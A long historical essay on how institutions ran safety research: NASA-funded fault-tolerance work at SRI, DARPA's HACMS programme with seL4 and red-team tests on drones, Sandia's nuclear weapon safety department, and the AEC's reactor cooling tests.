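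Because three computers cannot tolerate one fault, a larger system needs at least 3m + 1 units to tolerate m faults, so more than two-thirds of its units must be sound. If a procedure let 3m units tolerate m faults, three computers could run it by simulating m units each. One faulty computer would corrupt at most m simulated units, which the procedure could handle. Three computers could then tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

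Four units are enough to tolerate one fault. P sends its value to Q, R and S, each of them relays what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values, or a fixed default if there is no majority. If P is sound and S is faulty, Q receives the correct value from both P and R, so its majority is right even if S sends a wrong one. If P is faulty and sends three different values, Q, R and S are all sound and relay them accurately, so all three hold the same set of values and reach the same result.

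To tolerate more faults, the units repeat the relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. Distributing a single value takes 9 messages among four units tolerating one fault, 156 among seven units tolerating two, and 3,609 among ten units tolerating three.

The problem becomes much easier if each unit signs its messages in a way that others can't forge. Suppose P is faulty and sends a signed 0 to Q and a signed 1 to R. When Q and R exchange these messages, both see that P signed contradictory values, so both can switch to the agreed default. Three units can now tolerate one fault. Agreement no longer requires any particular proportion of sound units, but a computer that votes on its results still needs the sound units to outnumber the faulty ones, so in practice it needs at least 2m + 1 units to tolerate m faults.

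### What the target contributed

The result seems to be so general because NASA's target was so strict. Engineers usually dismiss a bizarre failure as too improbable. With a target of one in a billion, the SRI group couldn't do that, because nobody knew how to estimate the probability of a clock that shows different times to different observers. They therefore excluded only behaviour that they could prove was sufficiently improbable, even if the remaining possibilities looked "unrealistically malicious". A method that assumes nothing about how a part fails can be used for any kind of part. By 1982 Lamport and colleagues were applying it to missile defence, where the unit that fails might be an entire computing site destroyed by a nuclear attack.

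But some version of the 1980 paper's result would probably have appeared without NASA's contract, perhaps later and in a form that fewer people could use. In a note on the paper, Lamport writes that he had found the problem and written about it before he joined SRI, and that he doesn't know whether he or the SIFT group found it first. He credits the group with a much simpler statement of the problem, Shostak with the impossibility result and the four-unit solution, Pease with the solution for any number of faults, and himself with the use of signatures.

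Even with permission to publish, someone had to get the paper written. Lamport says this was his other contribution, since researchers outside universities don't depend on publications for their careers and generally write fewer papers. An agency that wants others to build on a result may need to pay for the writing as well as the research.

Voting protects against broken hardware but not against a programming mistake that every processor shares. To address such mistakes, SRI used formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. The researchers wrote a definition of reliable operation, followed by a series of increasingly detailed descriptions of the design. They then constructed machine-checked proofs that each description implied the one above it. Moser and colleagues note that people still had to judge whether the definition expressed what an aircraft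 needs and check that the physical machine matched the design. The group kept the top-level definition short because a specification as long as the program would be just as likely to contain errors.

NASA tested the finished SIFT computer at Langley and found that its protection against faults took a lot of processing time. In the mid-1980s, two NASA engineers, Daniel Palumbo and Ricky Butler, measured how SIFT spent its time on a sample workload. More than 60% went to voting, scheduling, clock synchronisation, exchanging messages to reach agreement and the rest of the operating system. They proposed design changes to reduce this overhead, which could reasonably have led an aircraft manufacturer to choose a simpler system.

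NASA also kept paying outside groups to work on the theory. According to NASA's *FM Past Program*, the research firm CLI used an automated theorem prover to verify the original agreement procedure and then a circuit design that implemented it. SRI verified an improved version of a newer procedure, which distinguishes faults that look different to different observers from milder ones that look the same to all. Treating every fault as the worst kind wastes capacity, so this work addressed part of the overhead that NASA had measured.

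### DARPA's temporary managers

NASA had a particular aircraft problem in mind, while DARPA hires people to find problems. Its programme managers usually come from universities, companies or other parts of government and stay for about three to five years, so they have little time to build a lasting power base and strong reasons to start something quickly. They choose the goal, select groups in universities and firms to pursue it, and can end a project that isn't working.

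Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that this model needs administrative flexibility and managers with real authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They think it suits research with a practical mission on "nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". An S-curve is the typical path of a technology that improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off. A nascent one is still near the bottom, where a modest amount of money might reveal whether the technology will take off. In an inefficient innovation system, promising ideas fail to reach the people who could develop or use them. By this account, DARPA's methods would have been a poor fit for improving telephone exchanges in 1970, when AT&T already had the money, the engineers and the failure data.

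Congress copied the model for energy research with the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which began operating in 2009. In a 2020 study in Nature Energy, Anna Goldstein, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis, and three other colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, firms in a related government programme and other clean-technology start-ups. The ARPA-E firms patented more than any of the comparison groups. They did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but had no clear commercial advantage over clean-technology start-ups in general. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the funding very well, because it included only 25 ARPA-E firms and the agency's managers were trying to choose the best applicants. Still, it suggests that the model is better at producing inventions than at getting them into use.

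DARPA responded quickly to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released on 2 November 1988. The worm copied itself across the early internet and disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Their administrators had no central place to report problems or get a fix. Within weeks DARPA had set up what became the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centre collected reports of break-ins and software flaws, passed them to the companies concerned and published warnings.

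CERT was more a service than a research project, and it produced no theorem comparable to SRI's. It gave a field with many separate victims a shared record of failures, like the one AT&T had internally. CERT could not order software companies to fix flaws, but in 2000 it announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company had fixed it. This put pressure on slow companies but risked informing attackers.

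### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

In the early 2010s researchers showed that they could take over a car without touching it. One method used a doctored music file that played normally on a computer but ran the researchers' code when played on the car's CD player. Military vehicles had similar weaknesses. According to Bellamy (2016), DARPA started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012. The programme's goal was to build vehicle software that a remote attacker could not subvert even with full knowledge of the design and source code.

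The idea depended on a proof about seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, a group at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre, proved that seL4's C code does what its specification requires (Klein, Derrin and colleagues, 2009). The group could therefore predict the kernel's behaviour in every possible situation, provided that their assumptions about the hardware and the code the proof did not cover held.

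Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the group's own figures for the work. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of C it covered. The project took about 25 person-years, including new tools that later projects could reuse, and the group thought it could repeat the work in under ten. Testing and student projects had found 16 errors in the C code before the main verification began, and verification found another 144. Heiser (2009) counts roughly 300 more errors in the design and the specification. Testing the code against that specification might not have revealed them.

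Heiser puts the cost of the proof at $6 million, compared with $87 million for conventionally certifying software of that size to a high security standard. The group's web page uses a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, which gives $8.7 million instead. The proof is cheaper by either estimate, but the size of the saving is very uncertain because the estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed DARPA's HACMS programme at different times, write in *The HACMS program* (2017) that two existing pieces of software were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. These were seL4 and CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy had proved correct at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Public institutes in two other countries had paid for this earlier work before DARPA set its target. NASA had similarly found a group at SRI with eleven years of experience.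 Agencies of this kind can move fast partly because others have already supported the relevant experts through a long period when their work had no obvious application.

DARPA assembled the people and tested the idea on real machines. *Building a High-Assurance Unpiloted Air Vehicle* (Pike, Hickey and colleagues, 2013) lists Boeing, NICTA, the software firm Galois, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota as members of the team working on aircraft. John Launchbury, a co-author of that Galois presentation, later became one of the DARPA managers. Recruiting managers from the research teams brings in people who understand the work, but they may have to judge former colleagues.

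Every researcher in the programme could examine and modify a hobbyist quadcopter, but only those with the right connections to Boeing could work on the company's proprietary Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to the helicopter. University groups could therefore contribute and publish their code without seeing Boeing's secrets.

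DARPA also hired a separate group of professional hackers, the red team, to attack the results. At the start, the red team took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The researchers then had 16 months to replace the software before the first reassessment. They wrote about 80,000 lines of code in languages that rule out common kinds of error, and proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team then had six weeks and all the documentation, but failed to break in.

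Replacing nearly all the software in a vehicle is rarely practical, so the second phase included a more realistic test. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One ran the verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other ran an unverified Linux system for the camera. They then gave the red team full control of the Linux partition. The red team destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly and got the same result. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a later test in which two pilots were on board during the attack and noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

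This is unusually good evidence for a security method, because the attackers were independent of the builders and had more help than most real attackers would. Hackers at the DEF CON convention also failed to break into a HACMS drone when DARPA invited anyone to try, Air Force Magazine reported. But failed attacks cannot prove that a successful one is impossible, and the tests excluded jamming, faulty hardware and anyone with physical access. A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. When other researchers stress-tested C compilers, they found errors even in CompCert, all in parts that its proof did not cover or in the proof's model of the hardware.

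### Nobody has to use the result

SRI could publish its results but, unlike a telephone company that had invented a better exchange, could not put them into use itself. Lamport often wondered whether the people who build aircraft knew about the problem, and in 1997 a former Boeing employee, John Morgan, wrote to tell him. Morgan had come across the SRI work in 1986, and Boeing's airliner designers had taken account of it since then. But Morgan said that in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the people working on military aircraft and the space station at Boeing did not understand the problem, and neither did those at McDonnell Douglas. This is one man's recollection and may be unfair to some of those engineers. If it is roughly right, a result that NASA had paid for took over a decade to reach people building its space station.

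Those who did adopt the work often chose the more expensive version, which doesn't use signatures. Many designers rule out signatures because the cryptography is slow. Lamport points out that an aircraft's computers need protection only from random faults, not from a clever forger, so a much simpler signature would do. He thinks most people have missed this and use 3m + 1 computers to tolerate m faults when 2m + 1 would be enough. For two faults, that means seven computers instead of five. Closer contact between the theorists and the manufacturers might have corrected the misunderstanding.

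HACMS's managers tried harder to find users. In the third phase they worked with military programmes on studies of ground robots, satellites, ship control systems and other equipment, each ending with a report on which tools might help. DARPA says it has since applied the methods successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In 2023, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the agency chose HACMS as its most important programme from ten years earlier. That is the sponsor's opinion of its own work, and it is better evidence of HACMS's influence within DARPA than of how many vehicles the methods protect.

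Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why companies hesitate to verify their software. Few engineers know the methods; one estimate from 2006 put the number of experts worldwide below 5,000. Verified software takes longer to produce, often has fewer features and usually runs somewhat more slowly. Verifying an existing program is also much harder than developing a program and its proof together, which discourages companies with a lot of old code. Most importantly, software companies have traditionally not had to pay for the damage their mistakes cause. Fisher and colleagues suggest that if companies in some industries were liable for that damage, verification might become a very good investment.

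It can help to keep researchers separate from the people who must act on their findings. If aircraft manufacturers had controlled the SIFT contract, they might well have asked for a cheaper computer and a less demanding target, and nobody would have had to consider clocks that give different readings to different observers. An agency can also fund a separate red team whose success would embarrass the builder. But the agency then needs another way to get the findings used. NASA and the Defense Department are both large customers that could write a requirement into their contracts, as the Air Force had done with fault trees.

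HACMS's managers hoped that if military contracts required proofs of correctness, companies would have to learn to produce them and could then use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. Congress responded to the programme in the defence authorisation act named after Senator John McCain. The relevant clause, which Fisher describes in *Formal Methods at Scale*, directed the Defense Department to study the methods but did not require anyone to use them.

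## Sandia and independent safety departments inside the builder

SRI's theorists worked far from aircraft builders, some of whom apparently did not learn of the theorists' result for over a decade. Sandia's safety specialists worked inside the laboratory that designed the hardware. They had the same security clearances and drawings as the weapon engineers and could run fire tests on the same components. From 1968 they had their own department, with separate staff, budget and managers, so a project engineer who disliked a finding could not reassign the person who had made it. Safety teams inside AI companies are now in a roughly similar position.

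William Stevens, the engineer who first ran the department, later wrote a history of Sandia's safety work, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). He names three conditions for sound safety assessment: firm commitment from managers at every level, some independence for the assessors, and deep immersion in the relevant science and technology. He ranks technical immersion first. An outside inspector can easily be more independent than a Sandia engineer, but would struggle to know as much about how a particular switch fails.

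Since 1949 AT&T had managed Sandia for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) without profit or fee, so it presumably lost no income when the government stopped a production line to fix a fault. Congress also kept funding for weapons research fairly level for decades after 1958. Stevens recalls that Sandia's engineers therefore expected to spend their careers there, and to still be there when one of their old designs turned out to have a flaw. Military officers usually moved on after a few years.

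### Sealed weapons and their accidents

Crews of the first American nuclear bombers carried the bomb's nuclear core separately and inserted it shortly before use. Before the core was inserted, a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, weapon designers switched to sealed pits, in which the nuclear material is installed at the factory and stays in place. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and were ready at once, but preventing an accidental explosion now depended on keeping electricity away from the detonators.

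Many of the switches that did this had small motors that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a loose or shorted wire could supply the same voltage. Other devices armed only when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real attack, but a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft is exposed to much the same conditions.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground, and the other came down by parachute with little damage. The parachuted bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe". Engineers already knew of other flights on which shorted wires or human error had left such a switch in the armed position. Parker Jones, a supervisor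 in Stevens's department, made this assessment in a 1969 memo, which became public in 2013 after the journalist Eric Schlosser requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Neither the Goldsboro accident nor a December 1964 fire in Indiana led Sandia to set up a safety department. In the Indiana accident, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway and burned. Stevens remembers no particular concern among Sandia's weapon developers about how their hardware had behaved in that fire.

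The next two major accidents happened abroad and attracted far more publicity. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. Fire destroyed all four of its bombs, and their explosives spread plutonium over the ice. The Air Force then stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air.

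### One in a million

Officials had been trying to decide on an acceptable risk of accidental nuclear explosions since the 1950s. Weaver describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate them about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limits of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs.

By 1967 a typical weapon requirement limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million, without making clear what the number applied to. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, worried about how this would look. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the risk for the whole stockpile was

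10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01

or one in a hundred, which no politician could defend. When Walske consulted Sandia's engineers, it emerged that they had meant one in a million per accident. He therefore asked for two separate limits, and issued them on 14 March 1968. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the text for bombs. In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use. With 10,000 weapons, the first limit gives a stockpile risk of one in 100,000 from normal operations.

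Sandia's staff had helped write these limits, now known as the Walske criteria, so they were less of an outside demand than they seem. After talking to AEC staff and the laboratories, Walske also told the AEC that he did not expect the new standards to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. He evidently thought that existing designs already complied or nearly did.

No one could have shown this by testing. Suppose the true probability of a detonation in an accident is p, and engineers put n weapons through realistic accidents without a single detonation. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than p, the engineers need enough trials that a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the risk were any higher:

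(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.000001, n is about three million tests. They would destroy that many weapons, hundreds of times more than the country had, and a single detonation would ruin the demonstration. Showing that weapons met the limit of one in a billion would require watching three billion of them throughout their lives.

Real accidents provide much less evidence than that. The United States recorded 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. If each one counts as a single trial, this record rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 9% per accident. The evidence is even weaker than this figure suggests, because many of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Accidents also differ, so burning a thousand weapons would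 reveal little about how a weapon behaves when it hits the ground and then burns. For this reason, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) concludes that no number of destructive tests would be enough, and that designers have to build safety in from the start.

### How Sandia got a safety department

Sandia gave its reliability specialists some independence long before it gave safety specialists any. In 1951 it began to assemble specialists who checked whether weapons would work, and kept them partly separate from the design groups. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, a staff member at Sandia's California site, pointed out in a memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that Sandia had far more people assessing reliability than safety.

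Brumleve's managers recalled the memorandum and kept a single copy on file. They told him to support his views with specific cases, but when he wrote a longer version, his department manager, Robert Peurifoy, refused to publish it. Stevens, who reviewed the memorandum, thought that it ignored Sandia's achievements and would have given rival agencies material to use against Sandia. He also admits that critics could say the recall suppressed a dissenting view. I think it would look that way from outside, but Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, circulated the longer version to selected reviewers. In late February 1968, about a month after Thule, Howard invited Brumleve to what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety.

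While on leave from Sandia, Howard had held Walske's job at the Pentagon and led the Defense Department's part in the recovery at Palomares. After the review he asked for proposals for a new safety philosophy, then chose Stevens to run a department that would look for one. Ullrich says the department was formed between July 1968 and January 1969. Stevens remembers asking for about six technical staff whom he could approve by name, a good supervisor and two years of funding. In return, the group would improve safety by orders of magnitude or disband. He told his staff that this was a bet, though he is not sure Howard saw it that way.

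The department was not fully independent. It reported to a director who ran no weapon project, but that director reported to Howard, who was responsible for all weapon development. Some senior managers called the department Sandia's "conscience" or "police". Stevens rejected both labels because he thought safety was the job of every project engineer and every manager above them, up to the president. His list of the new design group's duties included inventing and promoting safety concepts and advising projects, but not certifying weapons.

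The inventors could hardly be neutral about rival ideas, so having them do the certification would have been awkward. Sandia later separated the roles. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes a safety group with its own funding and management that reviews each new weapon. The group lists departures from the safety principles and lets others decide whether to accept the weapon. It was still small in 2014, when *Center 400 Surety Assessment, Engineering & Analysis* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2014) listed eight engineers, a technician, an administrator and a manager, with a duty to assess the stockpile every year.

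### What fire did to the circuit boards

Stevens's group first asked whether anyone could calculate the risk. Contractors were giving military safety panels large fault trees that ended in extremely small probabilities, although nobody had data to support numbers that small. To find out how hard an honest calculation would be, the group applied a computer program written for reliability studies to the wiring of an imaginary electric stove. The stove's switches resembled those of an early nuclear weapon, and its diagram was not secret. The first runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer produced far more possible paths to failure than anyone could examine. The group kept using fault trees to show the logic of a design, but Stevens and his counterpart in California agreed not to attach probabilities to their safety analyses.

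The group also burned and overloaded real components. Plummer and Greenwood write that earlier designers had assumed a fire would make a weapon safe, because a short circuit to its metal frame would disable it and soldered joints would melt and break the circuit.

In the experiments, which ran from 1969 to 1972, the plastics that insulated wires and surrounded circuit boards charred when they got hot enough, and char conducts electricity. Within a certain range of temperatures and times, every combination of board and plastic that the group tested was likely to develop short circuits between wires that the designer had kept apart. A circuit diagram was therefore a poor guide to where current would flow during a fire. Stevens had hoped to give designers a handbook on how components behave in accidents, but the main lesson was that the components behaved unpredictably.

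One of the damaged boards was of a type used in the warhead for the Walleye, a guided bomb that had just gone into production. Sandia's managers immediately urged the AEC to stop production and recall the handful of finished warheads. Engineers then added fuses to prevent the high currents that had caused the damage. This is probably the best example of the value of technical access, because the people who found the fault had the part itself and their managers could reach the customer before the weapon was in service.

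### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The group couldn't predict how a whole weapon would behave in a fire, so it looked for a design whose safety depended on only a few parts that behaved predictably. It had the basic idea by mid-1969 and presented it to the Defense Department in late 1970. Engineers later named the idea enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which has three principles.

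Isolation means enclosing the parts needed for a nuclear detonation in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other dangerous forms of energy. Current from charred wiring outside the barrier cannot reach the detonators. The barrier still needs a gate, because a completely isolated weapon could not be detonated intentionally.

Incompatibility means that the gate opens only for something that an accident will not produce by chance. The gate is a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link. A steady 28 volts cannot open it. It needs a particular sequence, often of 24 steps, each of which can be one of two kinds. There are

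2²⁴ = 16,777,216

such sequences, so a purely random one would have about a one in 17 million chance of being right. Electrical noise in a damaged aircraft isn't purely random, so engineers also chose patterns unlike anything that a vibrating wire or an alternating current would generate. In most designs a single wrong step locks the switch for good. The weapon does not store the correct sequence, which has to come from the crew.

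Inoperability deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Designers put a weak link inside the barrier. This is a part that the weapon cannot work without and that fails early. It is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, which is made from materials with a low melting point. In a fuel fire, the capacitor melts while the strong link and barrier are still intact, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier fails.

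Instead of predicting every accident, the engineers therefore have to show that the weak link always fails before the strong link. They can test this in an ordinary furnace. Which link fails first still depends on where the parts are. In the first generation, Plummer and Greenwood write, the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a small hot spot could have destroyed the strong link first. Later designers addressed this in some weapons by making the weak link a small explosive pellet, which the strong link held out of line with the main explosive.

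The principles also gave Sandia a way to support Walske's number. A modern weapon has several sets of barriers and links. If two independent sets each failed in one accident in a thousand, both would fail together in one in a million, which is his limit for accidents. By the formula above, engineers could demonstrate one in a thousand with about 3,000 clean trials of each set, or 6,000 in total instead of three million. But those trials would not rule out a common-cause failure, such as a rare kind of crash that defeats both sets at once. Weaver acknowledges that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. The one-in-a-million claim therefore rests on physical reasoning about how the parts fail, not on measurement. I find that reasoning more convincing than the contractors' fault trees.

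### Minority opinions

Sandia's specialists also advised the military groups that reviewed each complete weapon system, including the aircraft or missile and its crew. Most voting members were officers. The AEC had one vote, and Sandia's advisers had none. But the rules required every member to sign the report and the report to include any minority views, so an outvoted member could still raise a concern with senior officials. A Sandia adviser first had to persuade a voting member to adopt the concern.

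Members submitted about 50 minority opinions between 1960 and 1975. The AEC's member submitted more than 90% of them, with at least the tacit agreement of Sandia's adviser, and officers joined in about 30%. Stevens thinks these figures understate the effect of dissent, because many objections that one person raised later won a majority, so they were never recorded as minority opinions.

In 1970 Richard Shay, the AEC's member, worried that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits of a Polaris submarine missile. Two military members agreed with him but withdrew their support after the Navy offered some immediate fixes. Shay persisted alone and, with help from Sandia's metallurgists, arranged a demonstration that the metal shield around the circuits was fairly easy to penetrate. Walske heard the case, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.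 In 1974 the AEC gave Shay a special pay rise for this and other safety work.

Dissenters also needed managers to protect them, and without that support their formal right to dissent could have been worth very little. In 1967 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California were preparing an underground nuclear explosion in New Mexico to release natural gas. They planned to remove a mechanical safety device before lowering the explosive down the hole. Bob Reed of Sandia objected, and the scientists had to delay the test while they arranged to remove the device underground. Livermore's test director asked Howard, a vice president at Sandia, to take Reed off safety studies, but Howard refused.

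A later case tested Sandia's independence from its own parent organisation. In 1972 an Army safety committee, advised by Sandia, found that a new anti-missile system did not meet the standard for accidents. The Army disputed this, and Walske ordered a special study. Jack Hickman, from Stevens's department, worked on it under a chairman from Bell Labs, which Stevens calls Sandia's "parent". Hickman found that a single electrical fault could fire the Sprint missile's launch circuits, which Bell Labs was responsible for. The Army corrected the circuits. Because it could not fix some other faults in time, it ruled that crews would not connect the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

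### Twenty years of refitting

Military officers made a serious argument that any extra safety switch might fail to open when they needed it to. The Army had raised this objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to add sensing switches to missile warheads. If the services accepted one dud in a hundred weapons, a goal that a joint committee had set in the 1950s, adding two strong links that each failed to open once in 500 uses would take up about 40% of that allowance. In return, the two links could bring the risk in an accident down to Walske's limit. This looks like a good trade in peacetime, but the officers would have to explain the duds, while other people had to explain the accident at Palomares.

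Sandia's own leaders were also reluctant. By the end of 1973 Peurifoy, who had once refused to publish Brumleve's report, was in charge of weapon development. He reviewed the experiments with burned components and concluded that the older bombs carried by aircraft were a high risk. On 1 February 1974 his staff proposed a refit of these bombs to Sandia's top managers. Some were indifferent, and others defeated the proposal, arguing that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research.

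Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, then went directly to the government. In a letter of 15 November 1974, Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replacing four others. Until then, he wrote, aircraft should stand on alert with these weapons only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". The head of the AEC's military division and a senior Pentagon official who had been a manager at Sandia came to see the burned circuit boards. According to Stevens, both were reportedly angry. The two agencies responded by ordering detailed safety studies of each weapon, which Stevens regards as mostly a way to delay.

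The first weapon with the new design was the B61-5 bomb, in 1977, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The Air Force did not plan to use all of the design's protection on the older F-4 fighter. The F-4 lacked the equipment to send the bomb the right signals in flight, so the Air Force had required a switch that bypassed one of the two safety devices. Under its proposed rules, crews would set the bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it on while the aircraft stood on alert. Sandia objected that stray voltages had occurred on F-4s at least five times in four years, and that one had operated a safety device in a bomb. The Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, approved interim rules anyway and told Sandia to stop writing to its headquarters directly. A later review accepted the bypass. Sandia's representative thought crews should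 set it as late as possible, but he let the matter drop because the F-4 was about to lose its nuclear role.

Refitting older weapons took much longer. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted two of Sandia's proposed refits, asked for more study of ten weapons and excluded 17. It preferred to wait for new weapons. In 1980 Sandia's president told Congress that the budget contained no money for the programme. In 1990 a House Armed Services Committee panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the stockpile's safety. Citing the panel's report, Weaver writes that only half of the weapons had the new design that year, more than two decades after Sandia first recommended it. Plummer and Greenwood report that the oldest weapons still had no coded strong links in 1998, partly because there was no room for them.

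Some of this delay may have been reasonable, because refitting a weapon that is due for retirement costs money and requires extra handling, which has its own risks. Livermore also complained that the new design was making weapons unaffordable, and blamed it for the cost of the B77 bomb, which the government cancelled in December 1977. Stevens replies that the B77 used new technology almost everywhere. Still, the government kept weapons on alert for years after receiving Fowler's letter, even though its own laboratory considered them unsafe.

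### How much the department explains

AT&T's management can't explain why things changed in 1968, because AT&T had already managed Sandia for 19 years, including when nobody there was much concerned by the fire in Indiana. But it may have made the change easier. Bell Labs' head of mathematics had served on the committee that set the reliability goal, under a chairman who had moved from Bell Labs to Sandia. The separate reliability group that Sandia began in 1951 was also an obvious model for a safety department.

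By the end of 1968 there had been two embarrassing accidents abroad, and there was a new numerical requirement and a new group with the standing to investigate whether weapons met it. These developments came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The accidents probably mattered most for the timing, as in other cases where reform followed a disaster. Before 1968 an engineer could say that a weapon had never gone off by accident, but the requirement let others ask for evidence that the odds were one in a million, as Walske did in 1972 when the Army presented a weaker figure. Without the group, the response might have been another fault tree. A small group of experimenters working to a vague standard would probably have achieved more than a strict standard with no experiments.

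The department did much less to get its work adopted. Peurifoy, the manager who ran weapon development, finally forced a decision. He used the safety group's evidence, but he had more influence than the group and could speak for the people who would have to build the refits. This supports Stevens's view that project managers must be responsible for safety, and suggests an internal safety department needs at least one powerful ally among the builders.

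Nearly everyone who has written this history took part in it or worked for Sandia. Stevens is often candid, as when he describes the recall of Brumleve's memorandum, but he is hard on his opponents. Around 1981 an Air Force consultant, Harold Smith, examined Sandia's claim that old weapons would behave unpredictably in accidents. He concluded that short circuits would almost certainly disable them. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve". The charred boards seem to support Stevens, since they showed current taking unintended paths, but Smith's full argument might be more convincing in his own words. The accident record cannot settle the question because neither the old designs nor the new ones have produced an accidental nuclear explosion, so the case for the new design depends on the experiments.

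## Reactor safety research under a promoter and a regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), for which Sandia worked, was also responsible for civilian nuclear power. It promoted the technology, licensed the plants and paid for much of the research on whether they were safe. In 1974 Congress divided this work between two agencies. The same laboratories continued the research, including some unfinished experiments, so the effect of changing sponsors is easier to see than usual.

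### Why emergency cooling mattered

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, that heat can melt the core unless an emergency core cooling system pumps in more water. Engineers were confident that in a small plant the containment building would hold even if the core melted.

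Utilities then began to order much bigger plants. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American plants since 1975, designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts in the late 1960s, when operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, concluded that a melting core could breach containment if the emergency cooling failed. Protecting the public now depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had barely tested.

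The AEC had been planning a test since the early 1960s. At its reactor station in Idaho it was building LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), a small reactor whose operators would deliberately let the cooling water escape. By early 1970 it did not expect the main experiments before late 1974. The NRC explains in a longer official history that the contractor managed the project badly and that a change of purpose in 1967 nearly stopped construction for two years. The AEC also insisted on strict quality standards, even though the reactor was meant to undergo an accident.

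Promotion had its clearest effect on the budget. Milton Shaw headed the division that both developed new reactors and ran the safety research. The commissioners and Congress wanted rapid progress on the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. When the White House budget office refused a large increase, Shaw moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to breeder safety. Annual spending on safety research for the existing types fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

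The AEC's licensing staff needed the results but could not order experiments. When they asked for a study of designs that might withstand a melted core, Shaw's division ignored them. Budget officials asked why safety research should grow when the AEC was already issuing licences for plants it considered safe. The AEC replied that a construction permit did not allow a plant to operate, and that many safety questions remained open. The manufacturers would not fund the remaining research because they thought their designs were safe enough, and that if the AEC had raised the questions, it should pay to answer them.

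### The Idaho tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small "semiscale" tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break as the original water. In February 1971 the contractor reported "little or no cooling".

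The model was a poor copy of a power plant because it had one cooling loop where real plants had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests therefore could not show that a real system would fail. But the researchers had not expected the result, and the calculations they had relied on were also the main evidence that real systems would work. One researcher thought the core could probably be flooded but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

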